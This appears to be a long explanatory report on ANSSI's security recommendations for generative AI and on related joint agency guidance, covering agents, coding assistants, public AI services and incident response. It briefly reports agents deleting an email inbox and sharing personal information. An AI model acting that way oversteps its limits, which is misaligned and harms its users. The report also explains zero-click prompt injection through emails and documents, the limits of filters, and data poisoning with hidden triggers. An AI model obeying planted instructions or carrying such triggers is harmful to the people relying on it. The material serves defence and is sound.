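Researchers have found a flaw of roughly this kind in a real product. According to the German security consultancy Secorvo, the company Aim Security published details on 11 June 2025 of EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft's assistant Copilot with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The flaw was "zero-click", meaning the victim did not have to open a link or an attachment. At least one of the barriers has to be technical, because even an alert secretary cannot stop an attack that requires no action from her.

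### How far to trust the filters

Experts are pessimistic about filters. Germany's BSI has published a guide to countermeasures against attacks that hide instructions in websites, emails or code. The BSI warns that even leading AI providers struggle with these attacks and that there is "no single bullet proof solution", according to The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats*. Security Affairs' *Germany’s BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs* adds that the measures make attacks considerably more expensive and reduce the harm, but do not guarantee immunity.

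The security specialist Bruce Schneier goes further in a blog post quoted in Linux Pro Magazine's *Security for LLM Agents* (2026). He writes that nobody knows how to defend against these attacks and that "zero agentic AI systems" are secure against them.

These are judgements, not measured success rates, but they fit the mechanism. A filter has to distinguish instructions to the model from text that only looks like instructions, which the model itself fails to do reliably. Schneier's verdict also concerns systems that can take actions. If the hospital's assistant could only read and summarise mail, the criminal's email could still spoil the summary, but it could not make the assistant send anything.

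Even a very good filter gives limited protection against a patient attacker. Suppose a filter catches 99% of booby-trapped emails and an attacker sends 100 different ones. If each has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 300 emails, it is about 95%. Real attempts are not independent. Copies of the same email will mostly succeed or fail together, but an attacker who varies the emails and watches the results may do better than these figures.

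A stricter filter can also block more legitimate emails. If the hospital receives 5,000 of them a day and the filter wrongly blocks 1%, someone has to recover 50 messages a day, some of them about patients.

Testing helps if the hospital interprets the results cautiously. If it repeats the fifty-letter test with emails and none of the planted instructions works, the true success rate could still be almost 6% (at 95% confidence). The result also holds only for the kinds of instruction the testers thought of.

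R25 is still worth applying. A filter stops crude attacks sent in bulk, and each message it blocks alerts the security team to an attempted attack. But ANSSI presents filtering as only one layer of defence among several. An organisation should never give its assistant a power on the assumption that the filter will prevent misuse. It should assume that the model will sometimes do what an attacker wants, list what the system could then do, and remove any power whose misuse would be unacceptable.

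R27 matters more than R25 for this reason, but its wording is a little weak because "limited or even prohibited" leaves the choice to the organisation. The evidence supports prohibition for actions that send data outside or that can't be undone.

### From chatbots to agents

ANSSI wrote the 2024 guide for four uses: summarising documents, finding information or generating text from a collection of documents, chatbots, and writing code. Two years later many people were using agents, which act for them through web browsers and other tools, as Singapore's cybersecurity agency describes in its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026). OpenClaw, a system for creating such agents, had a claimed user base of more than three million by April 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *AI 'agent' fever comes with lurking security threats* (2026). A security company observed a dozen potentially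 dangerous actions by these systems, including deleting an email inbox and sharing personal information.

Several of the 2024 rules apply to agents as written. ANSSI already had plugins and automatic actions in mind, and R9, R26 and R27 hold however many actions the model takes. The difficulties come from the number of steps and how they combine.

R25 is designed for a system that receives a query and returns an answer. But an agent may take forty steps on one task, and the result of each step goes back into the model as new input, so the filter has to check every step. If it wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate steps, about a third of forty-step tasks will stop at least once (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%). Users who get that many false alarms will ask for a weaker filter.

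R9 has a different weakness, because it depends on recognising a critical action, and an agent can do serious harm through a series of minor ones. It might copy some files to a new folder, change who can open the folder, and then send someone the link. These are all routine office tasks, so a rule applied to each one separately would allow them all. The hospital would need a rule about the result, for example that patient files may never end up in a folder open to outsiders.

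R27 becomes very restrictive if the organisation applies it strictly, because an agent that reads web pages all day does almost everything in response to uncontrolled content. A scale of agents from CIANum, France's advisory council on AI and digital technology, helps show where this becomes a problem. In the third degree, agents carry out a sequence of steps and a person validates the outcome, which fits R9 well. At a bank, one agent might collect a customer's identity documents, another check them and a third prepare a credit decision for an employee to approve. The fourth degree consists of semi-autonomous flows in which the software becomes proactive, and the organisation has to decide beforehand which actions need no approval. ANSSI's 2024 guide gives little help with that decision.

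### The six Zero Trust principles

ANSSI and the BSI addressed some of these problems in August 2025 in *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust: Foundation for Secure Agentic Systems*. A Zero Trust architecture checks every request, even those from users, devices and programs inside the organisation's network. According to ANSSI's summary, the main recommendations are to limit the system's access rights, make its decision-making transparent and keep critical decisions under human supervision.

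ANSSI and the BSI set out six principles for the application level of AI systems, without prescribing particular technologies. For the hospital's mail assistant, they could work as follows:

- *Authentication and authorisation.* The assistant acts with the secretary's rights, and only for the task she has given it. It has no permanent key to every mailbox.
- *Input and output restrictions.* The system marks outside email as untrusted and checks both what enters the model and what the model asks other software to do.
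- *Sandboxing.* The assistant opens attachments and runs code in a closed environment from which it can't reach other applications. One user's session leaves nothing behind for the next.
- *Monitoring, reporting and controlling.* The security team sees unusual behaviour, such as a sudden series of searches for patients' letters, and can stop the assistant while it is working.
- *Threat intelligence.* Someone follows newly published attacks on similar assistants and adjusts the filters and permissions.
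- *Awareness.* Staff know that an email can carry instructions for the assistant, so the secretary understands why a strange draft deserves a second look.

The first four largely overlap with R25 to R29. The advantage of Zero Trust for an agent is that checks apply between steps, when the agent calls a tool or another agent, as well as at the edge of the system. But the principle prescribes no technology, so the architect has to work out how to mark an email as untrusted and keep it marked.

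Outside content can lose its marking when it is stored. If a clerk files the criminal's email in the hospital's document database, it may look like an internal document the next day, and an assistant that searches the database may no longer treat it as outside content. The system should record where each document came from and apply R27 accordingly. ANSSI's November 2026 guide to RAG systems covers how a system accesses, selects and uses external information. In presenting the guide, ANSSI warns that attacks on the components of such systems have been published and that attackers already exploit some of them.

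ANSSI was slow to publish advice specifically on agents. Its February 2026 threat synthesis still referred readers to ANSSI's 2024 guide, and in June its list of AI publications included the Zero Trust paper but no guide to agents. In May, the American cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and partners from five English-speaking countries had issued joint guidance on adopting agents, which the NSA said emphasized rigorous monitoring and human oversight.

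ANSSI published *Sécuriser un système IA agentique* on 30 October 2026, two and a half years after the 2024 guide. It belongs to the *Essentiels*, a series that condenses a subject into key practices and refers readers to longer guides for the detail. ANSSI may revise these texts as it gains experience and as the threat or the technology changes. The 2026 text is the place to start for anyone deploying an agent now, with the 2024 recommendations as a minimum.

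### The exercise of 11 February 2025

ANSSI ran a tabletop exercise at Campus Cyber on the last day of the Paris AI summit to practise responding to an AI incident. According to ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025), more than 200 professionals of 20 nationalities from 70 companies took part, alongside 50 facilitators and observers. Participants sat in crisis rooms, received the scenario in stages and discussed what they would do. ANSSI mixed AI specialists, security specialists, manufacturers and crisis managers in each room because it believed that the AI and security communities did not cooperate enough.

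In the first part of the scenario, opportunistic attackers exploited a critical vulnerability in an open-source model for office tasks, and data leaked through an AI office assistant. In the second, a state attacker compromised a critical AI control system at an airport by poisoning its video surveillance data.

The first part is much closer to what most organisations should expect. The day after the exercise, ANSSI's *Sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) described a similar poisoning attack on a warehouse, where cameras would learn to treat anyone wearing a certain colour as harmless. It called the attack particularly complex and said it would require extensive preparation.

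Eleven questions guided the discussion. Some covered the whole course of an incident, including how suppliers should tell customers about vulnerabilities, which signs would raise the alarm, the choice of models and suppliers, the first actions to take, the effect on important clients, and how to isolate the system. Others covered the risks of using AI in security tools and future ways of protecting models.

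ANSSI's *Synthèse des échanges des participants autour des questions directrices* advises cutting a compromised system off from the internet but leaving it switched on. Disconnecting it contains the attack, while switching it off would destroy evidence held in the computer's memory. At the same time, the organisation should start its investigation, activate a crisis plan prepared in advance, and notify the authorities where the law requires it. A hospital that rents its model can cut its own connection, but the supplier controls the machine on which the model runs and decides what evidence to preserve, so the contract should say what the supplier must do.

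Repair was harder. With ordinary software, the supplier sends out a corrected version, but retraining a model is expensive, and the participants pointed out that a new version can disrupt the customer's own fine-tuning. They proposed strengthening the safeguards around the model, temporarily replacing it, or making targeted changes to its weights. Because filters are unreliable, the safeguards are best seen as a way to gain time until one of the other two is ready.

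The synthesis contradicts itself on whether AI needs a new kind of crisis management. Its answer to the seventh question first calls for a significant overhaul of existing strategies, then concludes that building AI into them is enough. The second view is more convincing, since most of the first steps the participants would take (isolate, investigate, inform people) are the same as in any computer attack.

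ANSSI grouped the lessons under governance, protection, defence and resilience, and noted that they are not binding on the participants or the organisers. Several are easy to act on, such as including the people who run the AI system in the crisis team, making public alerts understandable to data scientists, and adding manual procedures for critical work to continuity plans. ANSSI's figures, which include a count of 57 press articles, show that the exercise attracted interest, but not whether anyone became better at handling an incident. ANSSI has published the scenario and instructions for facilitators and players in English, so the hospital could run the first part with its own assistant at the centre of the scenario.

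### Tracing an odd answer

Participants in the exercise knew they were dealing with an attack. In a real incident, the first sign may just be a strange answer, and somebody has to work out whether an attacker caused it. ANSSI's synthesis treats this as a distinctive task for AI incidents, because an attack is harder to tell from a malfunction than it is with other systems.

Suppose the hospital's assistant gives a nurse the wrong dose. Investigators would have at least six explanations to consider:

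| Possible cause | What investigators might find |
|---|---|
| An email or document with hidden instructions | The instructions, in the text that the system sent to the model |
| A falsified protocol | A retrieved document that differs from the signed original |
| Someone using a stolen account to change documents | A login at an odd time or from an unfamiliar place |
| A model that someone replaced or altered | A file or version that differs from the approved one |
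| An invented answer | No sign of tampering |
| Poisoning before the hospital obtained the model | No sign of tampering |

The first four leave traces, but the last two, an invented answer and a poisoned model, can look identical. An invented answer may never recur, because the model can respond differently the next time, and a poisoned model may give its false answer only to one particular wording. Participants in the exercise said it is hard to identify the word, phrase or input that triggers such behaviour. Inspecting the model's weights doesn't help much either, because no single weight explains why the model answered 50 milligrams instead of 5.

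Investigators should begin with the explanations that leave traces, partly because ANSSI still considers conventional attacks, such as hijacking an account or exploiting a software flaw, the most credible ones against AI systems.

Whether they can do so depends on the logs described in R29. ANSSI recommends recording users' queries, any processing of a query before it reaches the model, calls to plugins, requests for additional data, what the output filters did and the final answers. It insists on keeping the user's query separate from what the system actually sent to the model. In the email attack, the criminal's instructions appear in the full text sent to the model. A log of queries alone would contain only "summarise this morning's mail", which would make the secretary look responsible.

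ANSSI's list doesn't mention the model's version or settings. The hospital should record both, because nobody can repeat the query under the same conditions without them. Repeating the query fifty times, with and without a suspect document, is a good way to find out whether the document caused the answer.

ANSSI's account of the exercise also proposes keeping the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer. This reasoning can give investigators a lead, but they shouldn't treat it as a reliable explanation of the answer, because it may leave out what determined it.

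Logs this complete are dangerous to keep, because the hospital's logs would hold patients' details from queries, letters and answers in one place, making them an attractive target for attackers. ANSSI reminds organisations that CNIL's rules on personal data apply, particularly to how long they keep the logs. A short period protects patients, but if the hospital deletes everything after a month and discovers the leak after three, it can no longer find out which letters were leaked. One compromise is to keep the full text briefly and a shorter record of times, users, recipients and document numbers for longer.

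Sometimes the investigation will end without an answer, and the organisation should plan for that. ANSSI wants systems to withstand a long loss of their AI component, including when people no longer trust it and security analysis can't quickly restore that trust. Under R15, the organisation prepares a version of the service that works without AI, or at least a procedure for users to bypass the AI, during project design. Without either, the hospital's managers would have to choose between leaving a suspect assistant in use and leaving the wards without one, and they would be under great pressure to decide that the wrong dose was a one-off.

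The fallback must not have the same fault as the AI system it replaces. If someone has falsified a protocol in the document database, a conventional search of that database will find the same false dose, so staff need access to the signed originals. They also need to remember how to use the fallback. A fallback designed for an afternoon's outage may not be sustainable during a month-long investigation, when the hospital might need extra staff to sort its mail.

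The hospital can shut systems down in stages. Participants in the exercise suggested a "controlled downgrade", which for the mail assistant could mean removing its ability to send, then its access to outside email, and finally the assistant itself. The hospital can restore these in reverse order, with a few weeks of close monitoring at each stage. If nobody has found the cause, reinstalling the same model may bring back the fault, so a different model would be a better choice. Until the hospital has tested one, nurses can look up doses in the signed protocols.

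## Using AI coding assistants and public AI services

Many organisations use generative AI without running it themselves. Their programmers write code with a commercial assistant, and other staff translate letters or summarise reports on a public website. These organisations can't isolate the supplier's servers or read its logs, but they can decide what staff send to the service and how staff use the output. The most relevant of ANSSI's 35 recommendations are R30 to R32, on AI-generated code, and R34 and R35, on services that another company runs.

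### Three rules for generated code

Under R30 of ANSSI's 2024 guide, AI-generated code must not run automatically in the development environment, and a person must decide whether it enters the repository (the project's shared code store). Developers should have a tool that finds and repairs weaknesses in generated code. They should also check that the libraries it refers to are harmless, since a model may have invented a package name that an attacker has registered. A person should regularly give the assistant a set of fairly demanding standard queries and judge the code it produces.

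That last check tests the assistant, so R30 does not literally require a person to read every generated line. ANSSI is stricter in its summary of the guide, where it wants AI-assisted development "checked by humans" as well as tested with automatic tools.

R31 covers the code where a mistake would do the most damage. ANSSI strongly recommends against using generative AI to write blocks of code for cryptography (including authentication and signatures), for managing access rights, or for processing sensitive data. A block is a complete unit, such as a function or a script, so a developer could let the assistant finish a line in an encryption module, but not write the encryption function. The sensitive data category is very broad. In the invented hospital from the earlier examples, it would include almost any program that opens a patient's file.

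In R32, ANSSI recommends teaching developers about the vulnerabilities that researchers have found in AI-generated code, and how to write better queries. Its example is to ask an assistant for code, run a static analysis (an automatic examination of the code without executing it), and then ask the assistant to fix the weaknesses the analysis found.

### The report with Germany's BSI

ANSSI and the BSI covered coding assistants in more detail in a joint report. When ANSSI (2024) presented the report on 4 October 2024, it said it expected these tools to become an indispensable part of software development.

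Besides writing code, AI assistants can find bugs, propose tests, explain unfamiliar code to new employees and write documentation, according to ANSSI and the BSI's *AI Coding Assistants* (2024). They may one day translate programs from old languages such as Cobol, but the models of 2024 made too many errors. ANSSI and the BSI found no conclusive evidence that assistants increase productivity. In one provider's survey, developers who accepted more suggestions felt more productive. Another study found no significant time saving, although participants preferred the assistant to ordinary autocomplete.

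The risks they list are leaks of confidential input, excessive trust in fluent answers, poor or insecure code, attacks through the software supply chain, and use of the same tools by attackers. Most of the numbers come from four studies:

- Researchers at New York University analysed programs written with GitHub Copilot, in a study published in 2022. About 40% had vulnerabilities, and so did about 39% of the suggestions that Copilot ranked first.
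- A Purdue University team compared a model's answers to programming questions with answers from a developer forum. The model was wrong half the time.
- A Stanford team found that assistants suggested insecure libraries even when the libraries' own documentation warned of security problems.
- Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code in Python and JavaScript. Of the 2.23 million packages that the code imported, 19.7% did not exist.

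One cause of insecure code is old training data. For example, assistants still often protected stored passwords with MD5 or a single round of SHA-256. These methods are so fast that an attacker who steals the stored values can test enormous numbers of guesses.

ANSSI and the BSI tell managers that coding assistants are no substitute for experienced developers. Before introducing one, managers should analyse the risks, especially how the organisation handles passwords and keys. They should then offer an approved tool, set clear rules on which data staff may use with it, and run a trial that measures, for example, the amount of new code and the security team's workload. If developers produce more code, the teams that check it must also grow or become more productive.

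ANSSI and the BSI recommend that developers protect sensitive information, take training and discuss their experience with colleagues. Developers should also check generated code and "reproduce" it, which seems to mean understanding it, since the agencies ask them elsewhere in the same report to review and understand it. Programmers who rely too heavily on an assistant may lose the skill to check and understand code. The agencies also want developers to be able to keep working when the assistant is unavailable.

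### How often AI-written code is vulnerable

The four studies tested tools that answered one request at a time. By 2026 many programmers were using agents, which explore a project, edit several files and test the result. Agents are much better at writing code that works, but the security of their code has improved less.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 186 real feature requests. With the model Claude 4 Sonnet, 57% of the solutions worked, but only 11.8% were secure. In September 2026, the security company Endor Labs published results from a similar test, in which every task involved code that had once needed a security fix. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) reports that 87.2% of the solutions by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 worked and 37.4% were also secure. This means 57% of its working solutions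 left the flaw open, a clear improvement on 68% for Fable 5.0. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did about as well as Fable 5.1.

Ordinary tests miss these flaws because they check what a program should do, rather than what an attacker should be unable to do. Haynes gives an example from the compiler for the Vyper programming language. The old code stored an array's length before copying its data, so a safety check could pass when it should have failed; the fix stores the length afterwards. The project's functional tests all pass even with the two steps in the wrong order.

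These percentages do not apply to all AI-written code, because the researchers chose tasks that had already led to security flaws. In Zhao and colleagues' test, human programmers had written vulnerable code for every task, so they would score 0%. The results therefore can't show that people write safer code than agents.

Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) reports less progress. The company, which sells code security tools, tested more than 100 models in four rounds over a year, according to The Next Web's *AI writes half our code now* (2026). On average, 56% of the results were secure, compared with 55% in the first round. This average can stay flat even if the best models improve. GPT-5.5 reached 68%, while more than half of the models scored between 50% and 53%. An organisation can therefore reduce its risk by choosing a better model, and R30's standard queries are a good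 way to compare models.

Evidence from real projects is more favourable to AI. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites an analysis of 7,703 GitHub files attributed to AI, 12.1% of which had at least one detectable weakness. Python had the highest rate of any language. According to *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), developers undid 1.1% of the changes made with Anthropic's agent Claude Code, a rate 32% lower than for human changes in the same projects. The comparison is imperfect because more of the agent's changes seemed to be bug fixes. Developers also undo only the mistakes they notice, and a vulnerability can go unnoticed for years.

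Average comparisons of AI and human code may also hide the differences that matter most to a buyer. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares 26,283 accepted changes and reports that agents differ more from one another than from people on several measures of quality and maintenance. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) reports that security differences between AI and human code depend on the programming language.

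### Agents copy the flaws around them

An agent's results also depend on the existing code. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) set up 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects. In both tasks of a pair, the agent had to fill the same gap, where the original code once had a memory flaw. The only difference was whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. The researchers then ran an attack known to exploit the original flaw.

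GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a version that resisted the attack 91% of the time when the nearby code was secure, but 42% of the time when that code was insecure. Across five agents, the average drop was 35 percentage points. In a second experiment, agents wrote new web applications next to existing ones that they did not need to consult. The average gap was only about 8 points, so agents seem to copy flaws mainly when they rely on the surrounding code to do the task.

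Better queries helped only partly, which is a problem for R32. When the researchers told agents to be careful with existing code, or to follow good security practice, gaps of 11 to 32 points remained. OpenSSF (2025), an open-source security foundation, publishes sample security instructions that developers can paste into an assistant. They take almost no effort to use, but OpenSSF advises leaving out irrelevant instructions because they can make the code worse.

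A separate review step looks more promising. When Sun and colleagues asked three agents whether the vulnerable code they had just written had bugs, the agents identified the flaw in about 70% of cases. Without that question, none of the five agents warned the user in more than 12% of cases. Developers should therefore always ask, although the experiment doesn't show how many false alarms the question would produce on sound code.

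The results also point to a gap in R30, which covers only new code. An organisation that gives an agent an old, insecure project should fix the known flaws first, or the agent may reproduce them.

### Whether people can still check it all

Sun and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, 68% of whom used coding agents daily at work. They also cite a statement by Google that agents generate 75% of its new code. A ban on AI-written code would require most of the developers surveyed to change how they work.

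Reviewing all the generated code is possible but expensive. Endor Labs spent $672 on computing to test Fable 5.1, which produced 156 working solutions. Only 67 were secure, but nobody could tell which without checking all of them. Haynes estimates that this would cost $7,800, assuming an engineer spends half an hour on each solution at $100 an hour. Computing will probably get cheaper, but engineers will still need as much time to read the code.

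AI can do some of the code review. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, tested eight models on 265 real changes to nine major projects, including Firefox and the cryptography library OpenSSL. The projects had accepted every change, and nearly all of the changes had introduced a vulnerability. The models identified between 32.5% and 78.1% of these flaws, which the projects' own checks had missed.

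AI review still can't fully replace human review. All eight models missed the same 23 flaws. In 68% of the misses, a model had raised a problem in the right file but explained it wrongly, which could lead a developer to fix the wrong thing. Yang and colleagues could not measure false alarms properly, because a finding that doesn't match the known flaw may be another real one. Special security tools did not reliably improve detection. OpenAI's lowered the detection rate by 8.3 points, while Anthropic's raised it by 7.7 points at a higher cost.

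### What to keep and what to revise

The main argument for keeping ANSSI's rules is that coding agents increase the number of changes, which can produce more vulnerabilities even if the error rate falls. Suppose a team makes 100 changes a month and 4% of them contain a vulnerability. If agents triple the number of changes and halve the error rate, the team goes from four vulnerabilities a month to six. The code also looks better and passes its tests, so developers have fewer reasons to be suspicious. Rules that require someone to check the code are more useful in that situation than they were in 2024.

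But two of the bans in R30 no longer fit how agents work. An agent normally builds and tests its own changes, which means running generated code automatically. A developer who followed R30 strictly would have to start every test by hand. A better rule would let the agent run code in a closed environment without passwords, valuable data or access to production. ANSSI and the BSI already suggest isolating the development environment in this way to limit the damage from malicious libraries.

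The ban on automatic commits is also stricter than it needs to be. An agent can commit its work to a separate copy of the project and submit it as a pull request, a proposed change that someone must accept before it joins the main version. Requiring human approval for the pull request instead of each commit would preserve the purpose of R30 and let the agent save its work.

Human review should then depend on the risk. If the team above makes 300 changes a month, reading each for half an hour takes 150 hours, about one full-time job. If one change in six touches a critical module, reading only those takes 25 hours. Automatic analysis and an AI reviewer can check all 300, and people can read a random sample of the non-critical changes to find out what the tools miss. A small team could manage this. If people are required to read everything, they will probably approve changes without reading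 them.

R31 is harder to judge. ANSSI's list doesn't match the places where models fail most often. In Veracode's tests, 87% of results for cryptographic algorithms were secure, compared with 15% for cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run a script in another user's browser. Including cryptography and access rights is still reasonable, because one failure there can expose everything the module protects. In Sun and colleagues' web experiment, badly protected credentials were also among the flaws that spread most from neighbouring code.

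The part of R31 on sensitive data should change. It covers so much of a hospital's or a bank's software that developers are likely to ignore it, and they may then ignore the rest of R31. Review by a specialist would be a more realistic requirement. Organisations should also use AI to review critical modules that people have written. R31 does not forbid this.

### What must stay out of public services

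R34 applies to all staff. ANSSI compares sending a document to a public AI service with storing it on the supplier's systems. The supplier may not separate its customers' data properly, and when ANSSI wrote the guide, most services used customers' data to improve their models. The customer can't check either point and has to trust the supplier. Anyone who breaks into an employee's account may also find the document in the saved conversations.

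ANSSI lists what must never go to services such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, DeepL or Perplexity:

- classified information, and information marked *Diffusion Restreinte*, a French marking for restricted distribution;
- research that falls under France's scheme for protecting its scientific and technical potential;
- personal data, including contact details;
- the company's contractual, legal and financial data;
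- passwords, API keys (codes that give one program access to another) and other IT secrets.

People can easily break the rule by accident when they translate text. A hospital clerk who pastes a foreign patient's letter into DeepL, for example, has sent out personal data. R34 also covers asking a public service to produce artificial training data from real records.

R34 doesn't address coding assistants well, because the user does not always choose what to send. An agent opens files by itself and passes them to the model. If one of the files contains a password, the password leaves the organisation even though nobody pasted it. ANSSI and the BSI want suppliers to make clear which information can reach the model and to let users exclude certain folders. Keeping passwords out of the project's files is safer, because an exclusion list works only if someone remembers to update it.

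The two documents also differ on paid accounts. ANSSI justifies R34 by saying that the customer doesn't control the service, which is equally true of paid services. ANSSI and the BSI accept company accounts for coding assistants if the contract is clear about the use of data, and prefer them to employees' private accounts. A company account is a sensible compromise for an organisation's ordinary source code. For classified information or patients' files, a supplier's promise not to train on the data is not enough, because the data are still on its servers.

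### What a connected assistant can open

Some services connect to a company's email, document folders, code repositories and video meetings. The assistant can then find documents the user never sent it. In recommendation R35, ANSSI advises organisations to review the tool's access rights as soon as they activate it and regularly afterwards, for example every month, because an update may change those rights.

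Default settings can expose documents in two ways. The tool may have broader access rights than the person using it, so that a receptionist's question returns a file that only managers should see. Or employees' own rights may already have been too broad. For example, the hospital's salary list may have sat unnoticed for years in a folder that every employee can open. A receptionist who asks the assistant what the director earns then gets the answer in seconds. The assistant has stayed within the receptionist's access rights, so the hospital has to correct the permissions on the folder.

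A monthly review could start by using an ordinary employee's account to ask the AI assistant a few questions about salaries, disciplinary cases and passwords. Reviewers still need to read the settings, but these questions also reveal old mistakes in folder permissions.

### Bans and secret use

A common objection to strict rules is that staff will use the tools anyway. The UK Government warns its senior leaders that prohibiting or delaying coding assistants risks creating "shadow IT", tools that staff use without approval. ANSSI and the BSI share this concern, citing research in which some developers bypassed security rules to use an assistant.

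A ban can make a leak worse. In an interview summarised by Le Fil IA, an executive at the security company Glimps called bans on AI tools naive and described an acquaintance whose employer had forbidden Copilot. The acquaintance copied work documents to a personal computer and used Copilot there, so the documents still reached the supplier and were also on an unmanaged machine. This single anecdote comes from a company with something to sell and doesn't show how common such behaviour is, but it is plausible.

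R34 bans putting sensitive data into public AI services but does not ban the services. For someone who handles patients' letters all day, the rule still amounts to a ban unless the employer provides another tool, because almost everything they would enter is sensitive. ANSSI and the BSI therefore combine a ban on private accounts for business software with an approved alternative, such as a company account or an open model on the organisation's own machines. Organisations could also use a service on a SecNumCloud-qualified host.

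The French state provides its staff with Albert, DINUM's generative AI tool. Administrations that host AI systems must follow the state's cloud policy, "Cloud au centre". An official tool will keep staff away from public AI services only if it works nearly as well as those services for their tasks, so employers should ask staff what they use at home and why, and promise not to punish honest answers.

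## Agreeing guidance with allied agencies

Many of the AI tools French organisations use come from foreign companies that sell the same services around the world. ANSSI can tell a hospital what to keep out of ChatGPT, but it has little influence on how OpenAI builds the product. Suppliers are more likely to listen to advice that many governments give in the same words, which is one reason for agencies to publish guidance jointly.

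### Leading, co-writing and co-signing

ANSSI's share of the work varies a lot between joint documents. It led the drafting of the joint risk analysis of February 2025, and foreign agencies then co-signed the English version. It wrote the papers on coding assistants and Zero Trust with the BSI. For G7 documents, the member agencies negotiate a text until they all accept it, usually with one or two agencies in charge. Co-signing a document led by another agency can take the least work. British and American agencies call this "co-sealing".

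ANSSI's signature on a joint publication shows that it supports the text, but not that it wrote any of it. ANSSI lists the software bill of materials for AI on its web page *Jointly led international publications*, but in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) it congratulates its Italian and German counterparts on negotiating the document. Agencies can also join at a later version, as eight more foreign agencies did when they co-sealed CISA's update of its "secure by design" guide for software makers.

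Co-signing guidance creates no legal duty for France, because the texts are advice and ANSSI, as an agency, can't bind Parliament. Co-signing does make it awkward for ANSSI to recommend the opposite in France. ANSSI remains free to be stricter than the joint guidance, and its 2024 guide often is.

The agencies give several reasons for working together. According to ANSSI's *The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group*, members share threat analyses and good practices, and contribute to common guidelines. In the NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*, the British agency's head, Lindy Cameron, argued that AI was developing so fast that governments and industry had to act together. The same press release presents the foreign signatures as proof of British leadership, so prestige is also a motive. Co-signing also saves effort for an agency whose work goes far beyond AI.

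### The guidelines of November 2023

The NCSC, which led the work, and CISA published the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* on 27 November 2023, less than four weeks after the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Agencies from 18 countries signed, including the whole G7, Chile, Israel, Nigeria, Singapore and South Korea. CISA (2023) counts 23 organisations, because more than one organisation signed from some countries. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which would have to apply the guidelines, helped to develop them.

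The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023), one of the co-signers, publishes the full text. It covers all machine learning, not just language models, and divides the work into four stages:

- *Secure design.* The provider checks that AI suits the task, works out the threats, and considers security when choosing a model. This includes the consequences if an AI component "behaves unexpectedly", with or without an attacker.
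- *Secure development.* It holds suppliers to its own security standards, documents its data, models and prompts, and keeps track of shortcuts that it will have to fix later.
- *Secure deployment.* It protects the infrastructure and the model, prepares for incidents, and releases the system only after security tests.
- *Secure operation and maintenance.* It monitors what goes into the system and what comes out, manages updates, and shares what it learns from incidents.

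The main principle is that providers of AI components should take responsibility for the security of the users who depend on them. Users usually can't see or understand enough of a system to judge its risks. Providers should therefore make the safest setting the default. If they can't remove a risk, they should warn users and explain how to use the component securely.

One organisation can be both provider and user. The guidelines define a provider as any body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. The hypothetical hospital from earlier is a user of the rented model, but a provider to the nurses who use its assistant. This division is fair because the model's supplier can't know that the hospital has connected the assistant to its staff's mailboxes.

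The guidelines would also help with a risk identified in the hospital's analysis, that the supplier may change the model without the hospital noticing. Under them, providers should treat major updates as new versions and help users evaluate them, for example by offering a preview and letting them call a specific version. Providers should also supply good audit logs at no extra charge. Suppliers don't have to do any of this, but the hospital could copy these points into its contract and mention that 18 countries support them.

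### What the 2024 guide kept and what it added

ANSSI published its own guide five months later. ANSSI mentions there that it co-signed the guidelines, but it does not trace any of its 35 recommendations to them. Nobody can tell from the text which ideas ANSSI took over and which it would have included anyway. The overlap is considerable, though, and ANSSI is usually more specific:

| Subject | Guidelines of November 2023 | ANSSI's guide of April 2024 |
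|---|---|---|
| Downloaded models | Treat them as untrusted code; scan and isolate them | Forbid formats such as pickle (R6) |
| Actions by the AI system | Apply "appropriate restrictions" | No critical action without a person (R9) |
| Separation | Separate environments that hold sensitive code or data | A dedicated environment for each phase (R12) |
| Failure of the system | Be ready to switch to an alternative for critical work | Plan a way to work without AI (R15) |
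| Learning from users | Check and clean the data first | Do not retrain in production (R21) |

The last row shows how a co-signer can go further than the text it signed.

ANSSI also added subjects that the guidelines cover briefly or not at all, such as SecNumCloud hosting, dedicated GPUs and AI-generated code. It was able to be more precise because it was writing only about language models, and for French organisations that can use a French qualification scheme.

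The 35 recommendations leave out much of the advice on what providers owe their customers. They don't include providing free logs, letting outside researchers look for flaws, or publishing the vulnerabilities a supplier finds. Most of the work falls to the organisation that runs the system. This makes the guide more useful to a hospital deciding what to do next week, but an organisation that relies on it alone may ask too little of its supplier, so the older text is better for writing the contract.

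### A list of ingredients for AI

The 2023 co-signers had already suggested software bills of materials (SBOMs) as one way to document a model. An ordinary SBOM lists the components of a piece of software. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists ANSSI among the agencies for the 2026 minimum elements of an ordinary SBOM. An AI system needs an ordinary SBOM because it is also software, but this kind of SBOM is not designed to describe how a model was trained or where the data came from.

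The G7's cybersecurity agencies developed guidance on software bills of materials for AI through a working group they set up in 2024 under Italy's presidency. Italy's ACN and Germany's BSI led the project. BSI's concept paper, *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), came out in June 2025, and experts worked on the details from August to February. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements* in the name of seven national agencies and in collaboration with the European Commission. ANSSI had taken over the group's presidency in January, so it chaired only the end of the work.

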